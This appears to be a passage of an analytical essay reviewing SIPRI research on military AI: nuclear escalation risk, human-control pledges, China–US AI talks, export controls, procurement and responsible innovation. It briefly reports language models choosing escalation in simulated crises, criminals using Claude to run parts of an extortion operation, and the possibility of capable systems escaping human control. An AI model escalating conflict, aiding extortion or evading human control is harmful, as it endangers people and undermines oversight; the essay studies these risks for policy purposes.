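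The 2020 report describes the four steps as mutually reinforcing and says that states may take them "sequentially or in parallel". Its wording still suggests an order, since it treats awareness and transparency as priorities, calls a common vocabulary a prerequisite for joint measures, and leaves limits as a "final step". That order makes sense for rules that require technical understanding, such as testing standards. It is less convincing for a ban on fully automated launch, which experts from rival states already supported in principle. The main obstacles to such a ban are politics and verification, and more awareness would not remove either.

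### Escalation through conventional systems

SIPRI returned to the subject in September 2024 with a background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh on the promises and practical realities of AI in nuclear weapons. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, followed in June 2025 and examined AI outside nuclear forces. Such AI can affect the risk of nuclear escalation because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so a state that used AI to attack one for conventional reasons might appear to be blinding the United States before a nuclear strike. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads.

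Chernavskikh and Palayer were also concerned about decision-support systems, software that organises information, predicts events or recommends actions. Even when a person makes the final decision, such a system can influence it through the information it presents and how that information is worded. Prediction is a particular weakness. Software can use physical laws to calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but it has much less evidence from which to infer what an enemy leader intends. The paper cites a 2024 study in which language models in fictional crises often chose to escalate. Those models are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence about current systems. There is firmer evidence for the concern that users will accept advice uncritically, since armed forces had that problem with older automated systems.

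The danger also depends on how a country organises its nuclear forces. A misleading assessment is most dangerous where missiles can be launched within minutes and one leader can order their use. It is less dangerous where warheads are kept in storage or several people must approve a launch.

During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to SIPRI, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The time pressure came mostly from the missile's speed and the short distance, but it gives Pakistan a reason to automate more of its response.

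### Agreement on human control

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a joint paper for the NPT review conference in 2022. They and Pakistan endorsed a blueprint with similar wording at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States affirmed the principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

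The pledges do not define control. A "human in the loop" usually has to approve an action before a machine carries it out, while a "human on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Governments have not said which they require for each task leading up to a nuclear decision. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) argued that talks should go beyond "human in the loop" and set guidelines on how far and in what ways states may integrate AI.

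Critics' stronger objection is that no outsider can check such a pledge. To confirm that a command system has no automatic mode, inspectors would have to read its code, and Boulanin and colleagues accepted in 2020 that nuclear-armed states were unlikely to allow this. They suggested that a ban might have to go without verification, as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does. That precedent is discouraging, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

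A state could also keep its promise of human control and still let AI largely determine the decision. If software detects the attack, assesses it and drafts the options, a president who chooses among them is still formally in control. The United States tried to prevent this in 2022 by committing to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, but it did not specify which actions are critical. Some experts quoted by SIPRI say that without benchmarks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Officials from states without nuclear weapons have objected to promises of human control because they worry that these imply nuclear use is acceptable as long as a human orders it. Their concerns led the United States to drop the 2022 wording from its 2023 political declaration on military AI.

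SIPRI agrees that the pledge is insufficient and wants states to add more specific measures. It recommends that they examine early warning, targeting and decision support one at a time, identify which uses of AI are destabilising, and set standards for testing and accountability. SIPRI and the ICRC proposed three kinds of human control for autonomous weapons: limits on targets, limits on surroundings, and measures for human-machine interaction. The first two have little bearing on software that drafts advice, so control depends mostly on the third, which includes training people to question what the software recommends.

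This approach works better for decision support than for verification. No government wants its own software to mislead it, so each has a reason to adopt such safeguards even if its rivals cannot inspect them. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has less reason to give up automatic retaliation, and SIPRI has found no way to check whether it has.

Compliance with some of SIPRI's other proposals would be easier to observe. SIPRI suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, and says it might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not evade the ban by relabelling them. It also suggests rules of conduct modelled on the Soviet-American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Such rules could cover AI-assisted submarine tracking, which Australia, the United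 Kingdom and the United States tested in 2023. A ship's crew can report a drone that comes too close without knowing anything about its code, although underwater encounters are harder to detect.

### China and the United States

SIPRI had also proposed hotlines for AI-related military operations, and in September 2026 China and the United States agreed to something similar. A week before Xi met President Trump in Washington, members of a US-China expert dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The proposals listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* include a red line around nuclear systems and a hotline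 for incidents involving autonomous AI.

China and the United States took up the idea of a hotline. *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

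SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay by Lora Saalman and Fei Su, describes the summit as a significant departure from earlier talks. Biden and Xi had discussed AI on the sidelines of regional meetings dominated by diplomats. Trump and Xi met for dedicated summits in May and September, with trade officials and technology executives present, and set a November deadline for a follow-on technical dialogue. Saalman and Su think the broader participation let the leaders address more concrete mechanisms. But trade officials and executives do not run nuclear forces, so a technical dialogue built around them could easily leave out early warning and command.

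MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices instead of pursuing an arms-control-style deal. Their proposal is close to SIPRI's steps on transparency and joint safety work, but it leaves out the eventual limits.

A hotline helps after a missile warning only if there is time to use it. China and the United States would usually have at least a few minutes. SIPRI thinks a hotline might be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan, but nobody could settle a misunderstanding by telephone in the 30 to 45 seconds those two countries might have. A hotline could still help them before a launch. After a launch, their safety would depend on limits agreed beforehand, such as keeping certain missiles away from nuclear command centres.

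## Responsible innovation, export controls and procurement for dual-use AI

Governments can agree on where to put missiles because they own them, but much of the risk from AI starts with researchers and companies that own no weapons and may never have considered military uses of their work. If a university laboratory writes software that helps rescue drones find people, an army can use it to find enemy soldiers. The software may also spread to many countries before any government thinks of negotiating over it. SIPRI has therefore looked for ways to involve developers while they are still deciding what to build and how to release it.

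In 2018 the UN Secretary-General recommended responsible innovation as a way for universities, companies and governments to reduce the risks of new technologies. Boulanin and colleagues applied the idea to military AI in their November 2020 report. They considered what knowledge developers would need, how they could put it into practice and what might result.

In responsible innovation, developers identify the possible benefits and harms of their work, estimate how likely and how large each one is, and adjust the design or release accordingly. For example, a drone maker worried about attacks on airports could program its drones not to fly near them.

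The 2020 report proposed building on AI ethics initiatives and export-control compliance programmes, which many organisations already had. The ethics initiatives had accustomed developers to thinking about harms such as discrimination, but seldom about war. Companies and universities use compliance programmes to check whether they need a licence to send something abroad. The staff who run these programmes know about military end uses and suspicious customers, but they concentrate on legally controlled items, and much AI research is not controlled. A later paper, *Reforming export control regimes*, takes the reverse approach and proposes building forward-looking risk assessment and regular reviews into the export-control regimes themselves.

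### The risks from civilian AI

SIPRI's November 2025 report on civilian AI came out of a joint project with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The project included 24 events between 2022 and 2025, such as company roundtables and workshops for graduate students. Boulanin and colleagues drew on the views of more than 200 experts.

SIPRI researchers sort the risks by how the harm comes about, with misuse covering deliberate harm. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election campaign, a fake recording circulated in which a pro-European candidate appeared to discuss electoral fraud. He lost to a Russia-friendly candidate, although analysts disagree about whether the recording decided the result. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransoms and write threats. Armies and armed groups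 also fight with civilian drones made by DJI, which publicly opposes this use.

AI can also cause harm by accident. Chatbots that make up facts could gradually erode trust in public information, and a government might then struggle to calm its citizens after a cyberattack that many of them blamed on another country. Boulanin and colleagues also include the possibility that highly capable systems escape human control, which AI experts sharply disagree about.

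Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole. Automation could cause unemployment and unrest, and the states with the best AI could gain a military advantage. More armies and armed groups can use powerful models if companies release them openly, but if companies restrict access, states that feel left behind may respond with trade measures or new weapons.

The experts agreed that misuse was a real danger, and generally considered political misuse the most pressing. They disagreed more about how severe the danger was. AI researchers tend to worry that a model could give someone the knowledge to make a biological weapon, while biosecurity specialists are more likely to say that such weapons also take money and practical skill. Boulanin and colleagues think people give most weight to the risks closest to their own field.

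They argue that these disagreements need not delay action, because responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of the risks. This is convincing for misuse, since a developer can often change the product or restrict its release, but much less so for structural risks. No company can stop two states from racing each other by reviewing its own designs, and a model that works perfectly may still put people out of work.

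### What developers already do

Large AI companies have done the most. They test their models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions that measure, for instance, how much a model knows about making a pathogen. They also use red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of the model. They then add filters, restrict who may use the model and watch for suspicious activity. The tests can miss some kinds of misuse. OpenAI checked its early language models mainly for malware and misleading political content, but people used them for spam about a dubious medical product and for racist role-play.

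Companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse. Outsiders can't easily check this because the companies publish few technical details. Their representatives replied that details would help attackers get round the safeguards. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but not to keep out vetted independent testers, whom SIPRI wants companies to admit.

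Small companies said that dual-use concerns were rarely a priority and asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers. Professors said universities gave researchers little incentive to think about misuse, and careers depend on publishing. In July 2025, UNODA published a handbook by the same three authors that offers classroom activities on the subject. Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. It gives a good idea of where knowledge and money are lacking, but not of how much misuse the safeguards have prevented.

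### From a swarm algorithm to an attack

The 2025 report gives the hypothetical example of a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones, which academics develop to search for earthquake survivors and an armed group later uses in an attack. Several people could have intervened before then.

In the laboratory, the academics could consider how a military would use the algorithm, vet their research partners and consult the university's review board. But boards usually wait for researchers to approach them, and junior researchers in particular often do not.

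The best opportunity to prevent misuse is probably just before publication, the last time anyone controls all the copies. Once the full code is on a public site such as GitHub, an armed group can download it and nobody can recall it. A peer reviewer can point out the danger, and the researchers can leave out the most sensitive details of the method or release a version with reduced capabilities. Scientists who used AI to design toxic molecules, for example, published only the general logic of their experiment. Withholding details or capabilities makes it harder for other researchers to check the work or build on it.

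The group still needs drones, and a manufacturer can block flights over sensitive areas or refuse software updates to customers who break its rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, has developed ways to detect when someone has armed one. The experience of the drone maker DJI suggests that a manufacturer's objections achieve little by themselves.

A state can pay for training and independent testing before any of this happens. It can also use export controls, but how well they work depends heavily on whether the code is already public.

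### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In a 2026 essay for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains how they apply to AI. Governments mainly use lists of controlled items. They control software if it is on a list, or if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. They control technology, which can include training data and models, if it is required for a listed item to reach the controlled level of performance.

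These tests cover specialised work better than general work. Infrared images of tanks that a company has labelled for a missile's guidance system might well need a licence, but the basic learning algorithm used with them usually would not, because it has so many other uses. Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes the data easier to classify. Off-the-shelf models can also end up in weapons, but Brockmann thinks controlling all of them would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

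Governments can also control unlisted items through "catch-all" rules, which apply if the item is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The military-use rule does not cover most armies, because their countries are not under such an embargo.

Software and technology in the public domain are generally exempt from export controls. A state might therefore require academics to get a licence before emailing unpublished swarm code to a foreign partner, but it could do little once they had posted the code publicly. Even when a licence is required, electronic transfers do not pass through customs, so authorities have to find violations through audits and digital forensics. Some researchers also do not realise that sending such files counts as exporting.

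A rule that covers only the transfer of code, data or models would leave a further gap, because a foreign customer can use a model online without receiving a copy.

Brockmann wants states to specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, and suggests fully autonomous weapons as a candidate. States have no agreed list of unacceptable military uses, so licensing officers lack a common standard for refusing an export. Better export controls on AI therefore depend partly on limits that diplomats in Geneva have so far failed to agree on.

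### Turning a principle into a contract

Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, so they can set conditions. In November 2020, Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues asked in *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether the European Union could lead in developing best practice. They proposed expert talks on legal compliance, ethics and technical safety. They argued that a few European states acting alone were unlikely to influence the United States or China, while a shared position would carry more weight and help European forces work together.

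The EU has limited powers over defence and has traditionally kept military AI separate from its rules for civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues see the European Commission's October 2025 strategy for adopting AI, which includes defence among 11 priority sectors, as a departure from that separation. However, its defence part is about developing and deploying AI faster.

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) start from principles that many governments have already adopted, such as reliability and traceability. To build a system that meets a principle like reliability, a supplier needs to know the acceptable error rate, which documents to provide and how the buyer will test the system. Goussac and Boulanin divide procurement into six phases: assessing the need, specifying requirements, inviting offers, choosing a supplier, managing the contract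 and delivery, and reviewing the result. They particularly emphasize the requirements and the contract because safeguards are hard to add later.

For example, an army that wants software to find military vehicles in drone footage should first ask whether it needs AI. If it does, it could define "reliability" as a requirement that the software mistake no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones in specified weather and terrain. The contract could require the supplier to meet that limit, share its test results, provide the documents that military lawyers need and report any later change to the model.

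The army or an independent laboratory would then test the software on footage the supplier had not seen. If the software makes no mistakes on *n* civilian vehicles, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For a limit of 1 per cent, they need about 300 vehicles without a mistake. If the software fails, the army can reject it.

When an AI system passes a test, the result is valid only for conditions like those in the test. An enemy can change the conditions with camouflage, and a supplier's update can change the software. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want contracts to provide for repeated assessment. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires many states to review the legality of any new weapon, but it does not define "new", so it is unclear which updates require another review.

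Armies that buy quickly may be tempted to skip some of these steps. In Ukraine, military units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online market run by Brave1, a state-led initiative. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. In August 2023 the United States launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, instead of the several years procurement usually takes. The Pentagon has detailed rules on testing and AI ethics but has not explained publicly how they work at that speed. The United Kingdom set a three-year maximum for digital programmes in 2024 and has since launched a platform for testing AI models against its defence ministry's benchmarks.

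Goussac and Boulanin relied on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and found it hard to establish how governments apply their principles in accelerated purchases. They give no example of an army rejecting a system for failing to meet those principles. Their case for procurement is therefore mainly that it could work, and the British testing platform is an early sign of how it might.

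### Norms without the strongest armies

Critics of voluntary norms object that they bind only states that choose to accept them. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) give this objection some support. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, more than 50 states endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, issued a declaration calling for steps to put the earlier principles into practice (REAIM, 2026).

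Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that about a third of the countries present signed the declaration. Dawn, which carried the same Reuters story, puts the figure at 35 out of 85. The commitments were mild. For example, states were to share information about their oversight of military AI only "where consistent with national security". More states joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not among them.

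Some countries refused to sign even though they did not reject the principles. Delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, which shows how easily unrelated disputes can weaken a voluntary norm.

The United States and Russia have resisted even discussing military AI at the UN. Bruun and colleagues report that both voted against holding three days of informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva in June 2026, which the General Assembly approved in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Companies have also been selective about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to assess risks including cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Most major AI companies had signed by January 2026, but Meta refused, xAI accepted only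 the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had joined.

SIPRI's Boulanin and colleagues call responsible innovation a collective action problem, because everyone benefits if all developers are careful but each has an incentive to release its product first. They conclude that self-governance will not be enough and that governments need to coordinate on minimum standards. They also want governments to support independent testing, training and help for small companies, none of which has to wait for a treaty. They want the UN's new scientific panel on AI to make peace and security a regular item on its agenda, although its mandate covers only non-military AI.

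A state can also use procurement to make a voluntary principle legally binding on its suppliers, by writing it into their contracts. Even a government that has signed no declaration has reason to do this, since unreliable weapons endanger its own troops. But the government can relax its requirements whenever it is in a hurry, and its rivals cannot inspect the tests, so good procurement can make an army more careful without doing much to reassure its adversaries.

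All these safeguards are harder to design for agentic AI, meaning systems that can act for long periods without direct human guidance. According to SIPRI, Boulanin discussed at the A Coruña summit whether such systems pose fundamentally new challenges for international security. In the 2025 report, he and his co-authors argued that agentic systems need their own risk evaluations and technical safeguards.

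The extortion case involving Claude helps explain why. A benchmark can measure whether a model knows how ransomware works, but the criminals also used Claude to carry out parts of the operation. Testers therefore need to watch what an agent does over many steps, with the tools it would have in real use. Armies that buy agents face the same difficulty, because correctly identifying three hundred vehicles is a good test of software that labels images but weak evidence of how an agent will choose its next action.
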